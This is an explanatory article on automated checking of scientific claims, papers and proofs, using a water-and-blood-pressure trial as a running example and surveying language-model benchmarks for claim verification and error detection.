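# Automated checking of scientific claims, methods and proofs

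## What does it mean to check a scientific claim automatically?

Automated checking of scientific claims means using software to test statements that researchers make in papers, or statements about what research could achieve. A claim here is any statement that could be true or false. Most of the systems rely on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. The user gives the model text and it returns text, though recent models also accept images. Anthropic's *Models overview*, for example, lists image input for all of the company's current models.

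Interest in such systems has grown with the volume of research. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that studies research practice, puts world output at just under 4 million publications in 2000 and over 10 million in 2024, and says the pool of reviewers has not kept pace. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) cites a rise in submissions to the publisher Elsevier from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. Achim also cites one large submission system where reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Editors there more than doubled their invitations, so the number of acceptances held up, but each review now takes about twice as many requests. On arXiv, where authors post papers before peer review, Contaldi (2026) counted a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, and in October arXiv began to limit each submitter to two new papers a month.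 Some venues already use AI to review papers. The conference AAAI-26 ran AI reviews on all 22,977 main-track submissions, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026).

"Checking" covers several different jobs, and a system that does one may be useless for another.

### Six checks on a glass of water

*Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026) uses the example claim that one extra glass of water a day reduces blood pressure, and pairs it with a real trial. In that trial, *Effect of Increased Daily Water Intake and Hydration on Health*, Nakamura, Watanabe and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 60 healthy Japanese adults to drink two extra 550 mL bottles of water a day or carry on as usual. The analysis after 12 weeks included 55 of them. Mean systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) had fallen from 123.8 to 117.4 mmHg in the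 water group. Neither diastolic pressure nor fasting blood sugar, the trial's primary outcome, changed significantly.

Claim verification means deciding whether given evidence, usually a paper, supports or contradicts a claim. The machine receives the claim and the paper's abstract or machine-readable full text. It returns a label, typically "supports", "contradicts" or "not enough information", as in the benchmark SciFact. Developers then compare this label with the reference answer, which is the label the benchmark counts as correct. For the water trial, that answer is debatable. The effect is in the direction claimed, but the dose is larger than the one glass in the claim. The bottles held 1.1 litres, and participants' total intake rose by 656 mL a day. A strict annotator would probably choose "not enough information" and a lenient one "supports".

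That verdict concerns one paper. To cover more of the literature, developers add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model before it answers. A search on water and blood pressure might return *Association between plain water intake and risk of hypertension*, an analysis of a large Chinese cohort. The paper suggests that drinking about six to eight cups of plain water a day may reduce the risk of hypertension, and it calls for interventional studies. This evidence is relevant to the claim, but it is observational and concerns a different dose and outcome.

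Automatic checking can mean looking for errors in a paper. The machine receives the paper and returns a list of suspected mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues call their trial "placebo-controlled" in the methods section but "open-label" in the abstract, and the control group drank nothing extra that could have served as a placebo. They report 57 participants in the methods section, after two withdrawals from 60, but 58 in the results section. These discrepancies look like minor writing mistakes. A third could matter more. The text gives a p-value of 0.01 for the fall within the water group, but the figure's caption describes its p-value as a comparison between the two groups, and only a comparison between groups tests the effect of the water. Several authors worked for Suntory, whose bottled water the trial used. That is a reason for care but not an error, so a tool that looks only for errors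 could miss it.

Researchers have long used the names of the next three checks inconsistently. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) shows that some authors call running the same methods on the same data "reproducing" a study, while others call it "replicating" one. The Center for Open Science ran "Reproducibility Projects" that collected new data. The definitions below follow its *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). The US National Academies drew the same line between reproducibility and replicability in 2019, in definitions that *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes.

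A result is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data produces it again. To check the water trial, a machine would need each participant's readings and the original code, or at least a description of the analysis (here a two-way analysis of variance on the change since week 0). Its result could then be compared with the published one. A badly designed trial can pass this check because its arithmetic may still be right.

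A finding is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. Nakamura and colleagues removed three people in the control group from the analysis after the trial had ended, two for long-term use of medication and one for asthma symptoms. Another analyst might have kept them. An analyst might also adjust for weight, since the water group weighed 6.4 kg less on average. The team ran such a regression and reported that weight did not explain the fall in blood pressure. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes how people checked robustness in SCORE, a US programme on the social and behavioural sciences. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts tested the same question on the same data, each choosing their own methods. An automated version uses language models as the analysts.

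A claim is replicable if asking the same question of new data gives a similar result. Software cannot recruit another sixty adults and have them drink water for 12 weeks, so an automated check of a claim like this forecasts whether it would replicate. In the Predicting Replicability Challenge, run by the Center for Open Science, teams receive claims with metadata and rate their confidence that each will replicate as a number between 0 and 1. The organisers compare these numbers with the results of real replications using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

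Feasibility assessment means estimating whether something could be achieved with current knowledge and technology, before anyone tries it. Mohammadi and colleagues use the term a little more broadly, to cover whether a claim fits established knowledge and whether experiments could support or refute it. In their basic set-up, the model receives only the sentence about water and returns "feasible" or "infeasible" with a short justification. In other conditions, they add descriptions of the experiments, the outcomes, or both.

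It is hard to be sure that a model is judging a claim before it has seen the result. A model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing, but the cutoff is not exact. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with training data that runs to July 2025 but knowledge that is most reliable only to January 2025. The water trial appeared in April 2020, so a current model that calls the claim feasible may have been trained on the published result, in which case it has predicted nothing. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore keep only claims that date from after a model's cutoff, where the developer publishes one, and they acknowledge that this reduces the problem without removing it.

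### A theorem

Mathematics allows a stricter check. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even, because the numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, and their sum is 2(m + n). A person or a language model can put this theorem and its proof into the formal language of a proof assistant, such as Lean. The proof assistant's kernel (the small core program that accepts or rejects proofs) then checks that every step follows the rules of the logic, so nobody has to supply a reference answer.

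A person still has to judge whether the translation into formal language matches the intended claim. If someone types "multiples of four" instead of "even numbers" in the hypothesis, the kernel will still accept a correct proof of that statement, although the theorem is weaker than the one intended.

| Check | The machine receives | It returns | Developers compare the verdict with | A pass means |
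|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim verification | A claim and a paper, or papers found by retrieval | Supports, contradicts, or not enough information | Labels from human annotators | This evidence supports the claim as worded |
| Error detection | A paper | A list of suspected errors | Errors already on record, or errors planted for the test | The checker found nothing wrong |
| Reproducibility | The original data, with code or a description of the analysis | A recomputed result | The result printed in the paper | The printed result follows from the data and the analysis |
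| Robustness | The original data and the question | Results of several reasonable analyses | The original result | The finding does not hang on one analyst's choices |
| Replicability (as a forecast) | A claim and facts about the study | A probability | The outcome of a real replication | New data would probably give a similar result |
| Feasibility assessment | A claim, sometimes with partial evidence | Feasible or infeasible, or a probability | Later findings, or labels derived from papers | The claim looks achievable on current knowledge |
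| Proof checking | A formal statement and a formal proof | Accept or reject | The rules of the logic | The formal statement follows from the axioms |

### How a paper becomes text

Several of these checks start with a paper, and most papers are PDF files. A PDF records where each mark sits on the page, but usually not whether a number is an exponent or which column it belongs to, so a program called a parser has to infer that structure. Some parsers apply fixed rules to the characters stored in the file, while others are models that work from an image of the page.

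The source file is the better starting point. Many authors in mathematics, physics and computer science write in LaTeX, a markup language that explicitly labels elements such as fractions and table rows. Ginev, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that about 90% of arXiv's papers have LaTeX source. About 97% of submissions can be converted to some kind of web page, but only about 75% convert without errors. Source files are scarcer elsewhere. Horn and Keuper (2025) note in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* that S2ORC, a large corpus of research papers, holds 8.1 million papers parsed from PDF and 1.5 million with LaTeX source.

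The difference between LaTeX and text extracted from PDFs hardly matters for finding papers. *Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval* (2026) reports nearly the same search quality with both. A search can succeed by matching a paper's general vocabulary, but a check may depend on a single character.

Small parsing errors can change the meaning of a table or equation. *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) gives examples in which a parser turned 1.12 into 112 and −2.8 into 2.8. Each error removes a single character, so it barely changes a text similarity score, yet the second turns a loss into a gain. Parsers also separate values from their headers, which leaves a correct number without a label. In equations, a symbol's position affects its meaning, so a parser that loses the superscript can turn 10³ into 103.

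A figure may present results without giving the numbers. The text of the water trial gives the water group's systolic pressure at the start and end, but the control group's pressure over the 12 weeks appears only in a graph. A checker that receives only text therefore cannot make the comparison the claim depends on. A model that accepts images can estimate the values, with some loss of accuracy. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models that gave the nearest labelled tick on an axis instead of the value between ticks, and one that gave 300 for a point at 252.59 on a logarithmic scale. The source table behind a graph is safer to use when authors release it, but it is not infallible, since *PlotGround* also reports eight figures whose plotted values disagreed with the authors' deposited data.

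### How to score a checker

Suppose a checker goes through 100 papers, 20 of which contain a serious error, and raises an alarm on 25.

| | Paper has an error | Paper has no error |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 10 |
| No alarm | 5 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 15 + 70 out of 100, or 85%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. A program that never raised an alarm would have 80% accuracy but zero recall, so high accuracy alone doesn't mean that a checker finds errors.

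A checker can usually buy recall with precision by raising more alarms, so researchers often report F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example this gives 0.67. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a checker cannot get a high score by flagging everything. When both labels matter equally, as with "feasible" and "infeasible", researchers average the F1 scores for the two labels, and this average is called macro-F1.

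Some checks produce a grade instead of a yes or no, such as a mark from 1 to 5 for how well a paper supports its conclusion. Researchers often evaluate these checks with weighted kappa, which measures agreement between two raters, such as a model and a human expert. It corrects for the agreement expected by chance and gives large disagreements more weight than small ones, so a 1 against a 5 lowers the score far more than a 4 against a 5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

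## Can a language model tell whether a paper supports a claim?

Most claim verification systems retrieve papers, select the sentences that bear on the claim, and then use a language model to judge the claim against those sentences.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a typical method for the last step. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) each receive the search's five top-ranked sentences. They are instructed to use only these sentences and no outside knowledge, and to pay attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately". If the sentences neither support nor contradict the claim, the model should answer "Not Enough Evidence".

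A mistake in an early step carries over into the verdict. For example, a model might use the trial by Nakamura and colleagues to check the claim that one extra glass of water a day reduces blood pressure. A search would probably rank the sentence reporting the fall in systolic pressure near the top. The sentence giving the size of the bottles shares fewer words with the claim and might not make the top five. The model would then lack the information that participants drank far more than one glass.

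SciFact, which David Wadden and colleagues published in 2020, set this pattern for scientific claims. It contains 1,409 claims, most of them biomedical, and 5,183 abstracts to check them against. Annotators wrote the claims from sentences that cite other papers. SciFact-Open followed in 2022 with 279 claims and a pool of about 500,000 abstracts, which made the search much harder.

In *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues tested how well 23 college students and five language models could judge whether a paper supports a claim from its abstract alone. Their benchmark, MSVEC2, pairs 138 claims from fact-checking sites and science news with abstracts. The students scored an F1 of 0.66 on abstracts that support the claim and 0.53 on abstracts that refute it. GPT-4, with no worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.87 and 0.61. The students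 were not specialists and the newest model dates from early 2025, so these results are only weak evidence of how a current model compares with an expert.

Curtis and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and the students to judge claims true or false without seeing an abstract. GPT-4o was right on 90% of the claims and the students on 71%. Fact-checkers and journalists had already published the answers, so some of GPT-4o's correct answers may have come from its training data.

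Abstracts also leave out much of a paper's evidence. Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking*, collected claims from natural language processing (NLP) papers and found evidence in the abstract for a little over 60% of them. A checker has to read beyond the abstract for the rest.

### Full papers, tables and figures

In a full paper, the evidence for a claim can be many pages away from it. In the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, the claim of superior quality on two translation tasks is on page 1 and the supporting scores are on page 8. Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Validate Science?*, built the benchmark CLAIM-BENCH to test whether models can link claims to their evidence. Four PhD students marked over 300 pairs of claims and evidence in 100 AI papers, and six models then had to find the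 same passages.

On CLAIM-BENCH, the best F1 for finding claims was 0.59, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best for finding evidence was 0.47, from GPT-4-Turbo, which found 69% of the passages annotators had marked but returned about two others for each correct one. Some of those extra passages may be reasonable choices, since the annotators marked fewer than four per paper on average. These scores measure only how well a model finds the passages, not whether it can tell good evidence from bad.

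*SCIVER* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can judge if evidence from a paper supports a claim. Graduate students in computer science wrote claims about 1,113 papers in their field, and for half of the 3,000 examples they altered a correct claim so that it contradicted the evidence. The model receives a selection from the paper, on average about 570 words of text and one chart, sometimes with a table, and answers "entailed" or "refuted". OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate of 21 models at 77.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two experts averaged 93.8%, though on only 40 claims.

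o4-mini's accuracy depended on the reasoning involved. It was right 85.0% of the time when a claim rested on a single piece of information. When the claim also required knowledge of the field, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 90% for the experts.

Figures in the natural sciences often combine charts, microscope images and diagrams. *MuSciClaims* (Lal, Kashi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 505 claims about such figures in physics, chemistry and biology papers. Each claim appears three times: with its own figure, in an altered version that the figure contradicts, and with an unrelated figure from the same paper. Of the 12 models tested, o3 and o4-mini had the highest F1, at 0.72.

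Most of the models tended to answer "supported". When GPT-4o gave a verdict without reasoning first, it recognised 93% of the supported claims but only 23% of the contradicted ones. o4-mini recognised 84% and 57%. This bias is worse than the opposite one for anyone trying to catch false claims, because it lets more of them through.

The false claims in SciVer and MuSciClaims are edited versions of true ones. This is a weakness because an edit can leave traces in the wording, such as an added "not", and a model might pick up on these without using the evidence. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) edits the evidence instead. Annotators left each claim as published and changed a number in the table or swapped two names in a figure's legend, so the wording of the claim gives no hint of the right label.

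The original SciClaimEval has 1,664 samples from 180 papers in machine learning, NLP and medicine. Of the 11 models Ho and colleagues tested, o4-mini came close to human performance on tables, but every model fell well short on figures. The team also used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to convert the tables into structured text. Of the 100 converted tables they inspected, 19 had content that did not match the original, so a checker using them would have started from wrong data.

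All of these benchmarks are fairly small and cover few fields. *M2-Verify* (2026) introduces a much larger one, with 469,000 examples from 16 fields.

### Results from late 2026

The most recent scores come from a shared task, a competition in which research groups run their systems on the same data. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 14 teams on 906 test samples from a revised version of the dataset. Two teams reached 98.1% on pair accuracy, one of the main measures, which gives credit for a claim only if the system accepts the original evidence and rejects the altered version.

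The top six systems all relied on a feature of the test, so their high scores don't show that the problem is solved. The data contained both the original and an altered version of the evidence for nearly every claim, so a system could compare the two and give them opposite labels. A reviewer with a real paper has no altered copy to compare it with. The best system that judged each item on its own reached 73.8%.

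The two leading teams also ran their systems on the development data without the pairing. One system's score fell from 95.7% to 74.4%, and the other's fell from 94.3% to 82.7%. One team also tested two recent commercial models without the pairing. Claude Fable 5 scored 74.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.2%.

Pair accuracy makes these systems look worse than accuracy on single verdicts would. The system with 73.8% pair accuracy was right on 86.5% of individual items. If its mistakes were independent, it would get both items in a pair right about 0.865 × 0.865 = 75% of the time, which is close to its actual score. By the same arithmetic, Claude Fable 5 was probably right on about 86% of individual items.

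One wrong verdict in seven is a lot for a tool that screens whole papers, since a paper with 30 checkable claims would get about four wrong verdicts. Real papers may also be harder than this test. Ho and colleagues think people can spot most of the planted mismatches fairly easily, and that it is unclear how often such mismatches occur in real papers. They expect more trouble where the evidence is scattered through a long document or takes expertise to interpret, as a medical scan does.

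### Claims with several conditions

Many claims contain more than one condition, and a checker should accept such a claim only if the evidence supports every condition. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested whether models apply this rule. One of their examples concerns who could join a breast cancer trial. The claim has three main conditions:

1. Patients must have invasive breast cancer that is HER2-positive, meaning that the tumour makes too much of a protein called HER2.
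2. The tumour must be larger than 2 cm.
3. Women can enrol regardless of their geographic or ethnic background.

The trial's rules match the claim on diagnosis and tumour size, but they also restrict the trial to Japanese women, so the claim is false. A checker that looks only at the most prominent condition, here the diagnosis, finds it in the rules and wrongly accepts the claim. The claim about water could be misjudged in a similar way, because the effect on blood pressure is prominent and the dose is easy to overlook.

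Many benchmarks cannot catch this shortcut because their false claims usually change one conspicuous element, such as a number or the direction of a trend. If the false claim said "HER2-negative", a checker that examines every condition would reject it, and so would one that looks only at the diagnosis. The two checkers get different scores only when the error is in a less obvious part of the claim.

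| Claim about who can enrol | Correct verdict | Checker that examines every condition | Checker that examines only the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HER2-positive, over 2 cm, Japanese women only | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| HER2-negative, over 2 cm, Japanese women only | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| HER2-positive, over 2 cm, women of any background | Reject | Reject | **Accept** |

MSVEC2 can't be used to detect the shortcut either, because Curtis and colleagues removed compound claims from it. For example, they removed the claim that a third of us can no longer see the Milky Way and that this harms our health.

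To make false claims with less obvious errors, Liu and colleagues started from true claims in three existing benchmarks, which cover clinical trials, tables and charts. They had GPT-5-mini list the basic facts in the evidence and combine them step by step into conclusions. The model then introduced an error into one of the later steps, without changing the facts, and wrote a false claim to match. One author checked the 685 resulting claims and kept 583. Most of the discarded claims were ambiguous.

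All eight commercial models rejected fewer of these claims than of the ordinary false ones, on all three kinds of evidence. The largest drops were on charts, as these four models show:

| Model (charts only) | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False claims with a less obvious error rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
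| o4-mini | 78.9% | 87.8% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted almost four in ten of the harder false claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer, but they also rejected nearly half of the true claims, so part of their advantage is a general tendency to reject claims. GPT-5.4 did better on tables, where it accepted 75.5% of the true claims and still rejected 91.0% of the harder false ones. Its drop there was only 2 points, within the sampling error that Liu and colleagues give.

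Models may miss these errors because they overlook the relevant facts or because they fail to combine them. When Liu and colleagues gave the models a list of the relevant facts, performance did not consistently improve. Accuracy rose when they also explained how the facts fit together, which suggests that the models have trouble combining them.

The team then told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supported all of it. In one version, the model first had to split the claim into parts. It rejected more of the harder false claims, but also more of the true ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can make a model stricter or more lenient but cannot fix the underlying weakness. That is plausible for Gemini 3.0 Flash, but they didn't try the splitting step on any other model, and a stronger one might gain more from it.

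Some newer systems build in the strict rule anyway. *SciLens* (2026) describes a prompt that permits "supported" only when the evidence backs every central part of the claim. If any part is missing or unclear, the model must answer "refuted". This guards against the shortcut, but it merges two of the three usual labels, so a user who sees "refuted" cannot tell whether the paper contradicts the claim or does not address part of it.

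### Is one paper enough?

Even a checker that reads a paper perfectly can only report what is in that paper. Physicists once reported that the nucleus niobium-86 has an isomeric state (a relatively long-lived excited state) with a half-life of about 56 seconds, but later work showed that the state does not exist. A checker that read only the original report should answer "supported", although the claim is false.

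The niobium claim is one of 718 in a benchmark from *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The claims come from five expert-maintained databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics, and each reference answer reflects the experts' view of the whole literature. On 406 of the biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the reference answer 60.3% of the time when it read a single abstract from an expert's reference.

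Simply giving the model more papers to read lowered agreement, to 52.2% with five abstracts from a search. The model often found no explicit support in what it had read and treated its absence as a refutation.

Ai and colleagues got better results with a system called ProClaim, which searches in rounds. It extracts facts from each paper and records whether they support or oppose the claim. A small separate model then estimates whether the recorded facts are sufficient to stop searching. ProClaim agreed with the reference answers on 73% of all 718 claims. Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents, reached 68% with the same underlying model and search tools.

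The form of the evidence mattered as well as the amount. In a test on 200 claims, Ai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same set of papers in three forms. The model agreed with the reference answers on 65% of claims when given abstracts, 70% when given full texts where available, and 77% when given only the extracted facts. ProClaim still did poorly in nuclear physics, with 52% agreement.

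*SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) puts more weight on letting users inspect the evidence. It searches an index of over 214 million papers and processes up to 15 for each claim. From each relevant paper it takes the most pertinent sentence and notes whether the support is full or conditional, for instance because the study used mice or had a small sample. It also notes whether the sentence reports a main finding or only background. The user gets a summary with a link for every statement, and a verdict ranging from fully supported to not supported.

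Two annotators examined about 300 of SciTrue's attributions, for 60 claims. They found the cited sentence or an equivalent one in the source in 96.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for a version of GPT-4o with web search and 81.0% for Perplexity Sonar Pro. SciTrue's verdicts agreed with its summaries 97.8% of the time.

However, the annotators had no reference answers for the claims, so nobody knows how often the verdicts were right. A reference answer would be hard to supply for some claims, such as "Universal basic income will eliminate poverty." SciTrue's links still help users see where a verdict came from, which is useful when the verdict is wrong.

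A claim that was correct when published can also go out of date. A method that gave the best translations in 2010 may be far worse than today's methods. Maab and Yamagishi had models sort NLP claims from papers published between 2000 and 2024 into "advanced", "outdated" and "still holds true". They had no reference answers for these labels, so they could not measure how often the models were right.

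The expert databases that Ai and colleagues used offer a partial solution, because curators remove or correct entries as the evidence changes. Some of the benchmark's refuted claims are entries that curators had accepted in an earlier release. Most fields have no such database, so a checker has to work out from the papers alone which results are still valid.

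## Can a language model find the errors in a paper?

An error checker has to work out what might be wrong with a paper without being given a claim to check. Finding some mistakes in reported statistics doesn't require a language model.

### Checking the arithmetic

Psychologists usually report a statistical test in a fixed format, such as "t(53) = 3.59, p < .001". The type of test, the number in brackets (which depends on the sample size) and the test statistic together determine the p-value. A free program called statcheck searches a paper for these strings, recalculates each p-value and lists the ones that don't match what the paper reports. In the example above, the recalculated p-value is about 0.0007, so the result passes.

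*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a way to check whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible for the number of values averaged. In its mock example, 28 people rate how far they believe that pigs can fly, using whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the reported mean is 5.19. The 28 ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18, and a total of 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so something in the report is wrong.

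The test can't show what went wrong. The control group in the same example has 27 people and a mean of 3.86, which is also impossible, because the nearest possible values are 3.85 and 3.89. But if someone had swapped the two group sizes, a harmless mistake, both means would be possible, because 140/27 rounds to 5.19 and 108/28 rounds to 3.86. An impossible mean could also come from missing answers that the researchers forgot to mention, or from invented data.

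GRIM works only for small samples. With 28 people, 28 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible, so the test would catch about 72% of means chosen at random. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal value is possible, so the test catches nothing. It can also mislead when the data are not whole numbers or when the paper is unclear about how many people answered. Neither program can find a gap in a proof or a conclusion that the experiment doesn't support, so researchers have turned to language models for those.

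### Errors that authors have admitted

To test an error checker, researchers need papers with known errors. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that the papers' own authors had admitted, searching papers withdrawn from arXiv and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published work. Their benchmark, SPOT, has 83 papers and 91 errors, 32 of which led to a retraction. The most common errors are faulty equations or proofs (37) and duplicated images (27).

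Ten models received the text and figures of each paper and had to list every error with its location. OpenAI's o3 did best, but it found only 21.1% of the known errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched one. Its results varied from run to run, so in four attempts it found 37.8% of the known errors at least once. It did much better on equations and proofs, where it found 62.6% in four attempts, but it found none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated images in four attempts.

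That was in spring 2025. In June 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reported results on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, which had 29 errors in equations or proofs between them. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%). The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs the same model many times, found 26 (89.7%).

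PAT first divides a paper into segments by theme and gives the denser segments more computing time. Separate agents then check the segments, each with access to the whole paper. A final agent merges their reports and searches the web to catch invented papers or theorems. The extra effort seems to help most when a claim looks plausible. In a paper on dual Banach spaces (a topic in functional analysis), a single model call accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

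Jayaram and colleagues list o3's 21.1% next to these figures as the previous best, which makes progress look faster than it was. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images. They acknowledge that their grader was also more lenient, because it accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The withdrawal notices were public, so a newer model may have seen some of them in training. The test also doesn't count false alarms.

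### Planted errors

Errors that authors have admitted are slow to collect, so most researchers plant errors in papers instead. They then know exactly what a checker should find, although planted errors may differ from the ones authors make.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to rewrite passages in papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference so that a key claim no longer held. This produced 713 paper-error pairs. Five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 had the right passage in its top ten 39.1% of the time and in its top three 19.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, with the right passage in its top ten 19.8% of the time.

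In three tests from 2026, newer models found considerably more errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The system that did best was OpenAIReview, which is open-source and comes from a University of Chicago lab, not OpenAI. It goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, which helps it detect when a later passage contradicts an earlier one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. They also built their own system, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers and reads the cited papers to check citations.

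| Test | Papers | Best system | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5, with ten guesses | 39.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5.5 with long instructions | 81.1% |

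The rows are not strictly comparable, since each group planted its own kinds of error. Some of the planted errors may not be real errors. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 of theirs and judged 33 to be valid.

A checker's score also depends heavily on what the user asks for. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found more than half of the admitted errors in the PAT test, found 11.9% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when Zubeldia and colleagues asked it, in one sentence, to write a referee report. With 978 lines of instructions on what to check, it found 37.3%. The coding agent Claude Code found 28.8% of the errors with the one-sentence request and 61.0% with the long instructions. It could run code in both conditions, but it wrote no scripts with the one-sentence request and 21 across the astrophysics papers with the long instructions.

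*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) reports far lower scores for two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large. They found 12.1% of 145 planted errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. Half of the reviews they wrote without access to the figures described the figures anyway. These results are a reason to be wary of small, cheap reviewers, but they are little evidence of what the best models could do by then.

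Missing information is harder to find than wrong information. Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one of the seven, Litvak had removed the details of pre-registration (a plan filed before the study) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing details.

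Human reviewers miss planted errors too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. But finding such flaws is only part of a reviewer's job. Nguyen and colleagues compared the comments of AI systems and human reviewers on the same papers. The humans wrote only 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other questions concerning the whole paper.

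### False alarms

The scores for planted errors leave out false alarms, and some models flag almost every paper.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, April 2026) tested three open models without web access. The models recognised between 12% and 18% of 161 widely discussed retracted articles as retracted when given their titles and abstracts. Thelwall then gave the models the full text of about 34,000 articles from eight journals and asked whether each contained any "clear errors" in its research methods. The prompt told the models to leave out anything they were unsure about.

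Across the eight journals, Gemma 3 27B flagged clear errors in 99% of the articles for which it gave a usable answer, GPT-OSS 120B in 89% and DeepSeek R1 in 80%. The rates varied more by model than by journal. Thelwall checked the models' claims about 30 articles by hand. Some were wrong, and some were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two plausibly identified a real problem, and those were too complex to settle.

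The precision of such a checker can't be much higher than the base rate, the share of papers that contain an error. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 papers have a serious error in their methods and, generously, that each model flags all 50. The last row of the table shows the example checker from the first section, which finds 75% of the errors and flags 12.5% of the sound papers.

| Checker | Articles flagged per 1,000 | Flags that are right | Precision |
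|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 989 | 50 at most | 5.1% at most |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 889 | 50 at most | 5.6% at most |
| DeepSeek R1 | 797 | 50 at most | 6.3% at most |
| Example checker | 156 | About 38 | 24% |

A flag from Gemma 3 is almost useless to an editor, because a flagged article is about as likely to contain an error as a randomly chosen one. The example checker is much more useful, but three of its four flags are wrong. Its precision was 60% in the first section only because a fifth of the papers there contained an error.

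The rarer an error is, the larger the share of a model's flags that are wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates this for tools that look for invented references. If 2% of references are invented, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. These figures imply that the model is only about twice as likely to flag an invented reference as a real one.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger model, GPT-5, and a broader definition of an error. It searched 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or numbers that differ between the text and a table. A second pass with GPT-5 removed flags that looked wrong. The checker still flagged 99.2% of the papers, about the same share as Gemma 3, with an average of 4.7 flags per paper. But when the researchers examined 316 of the flags, they confirmed 263 as real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%.

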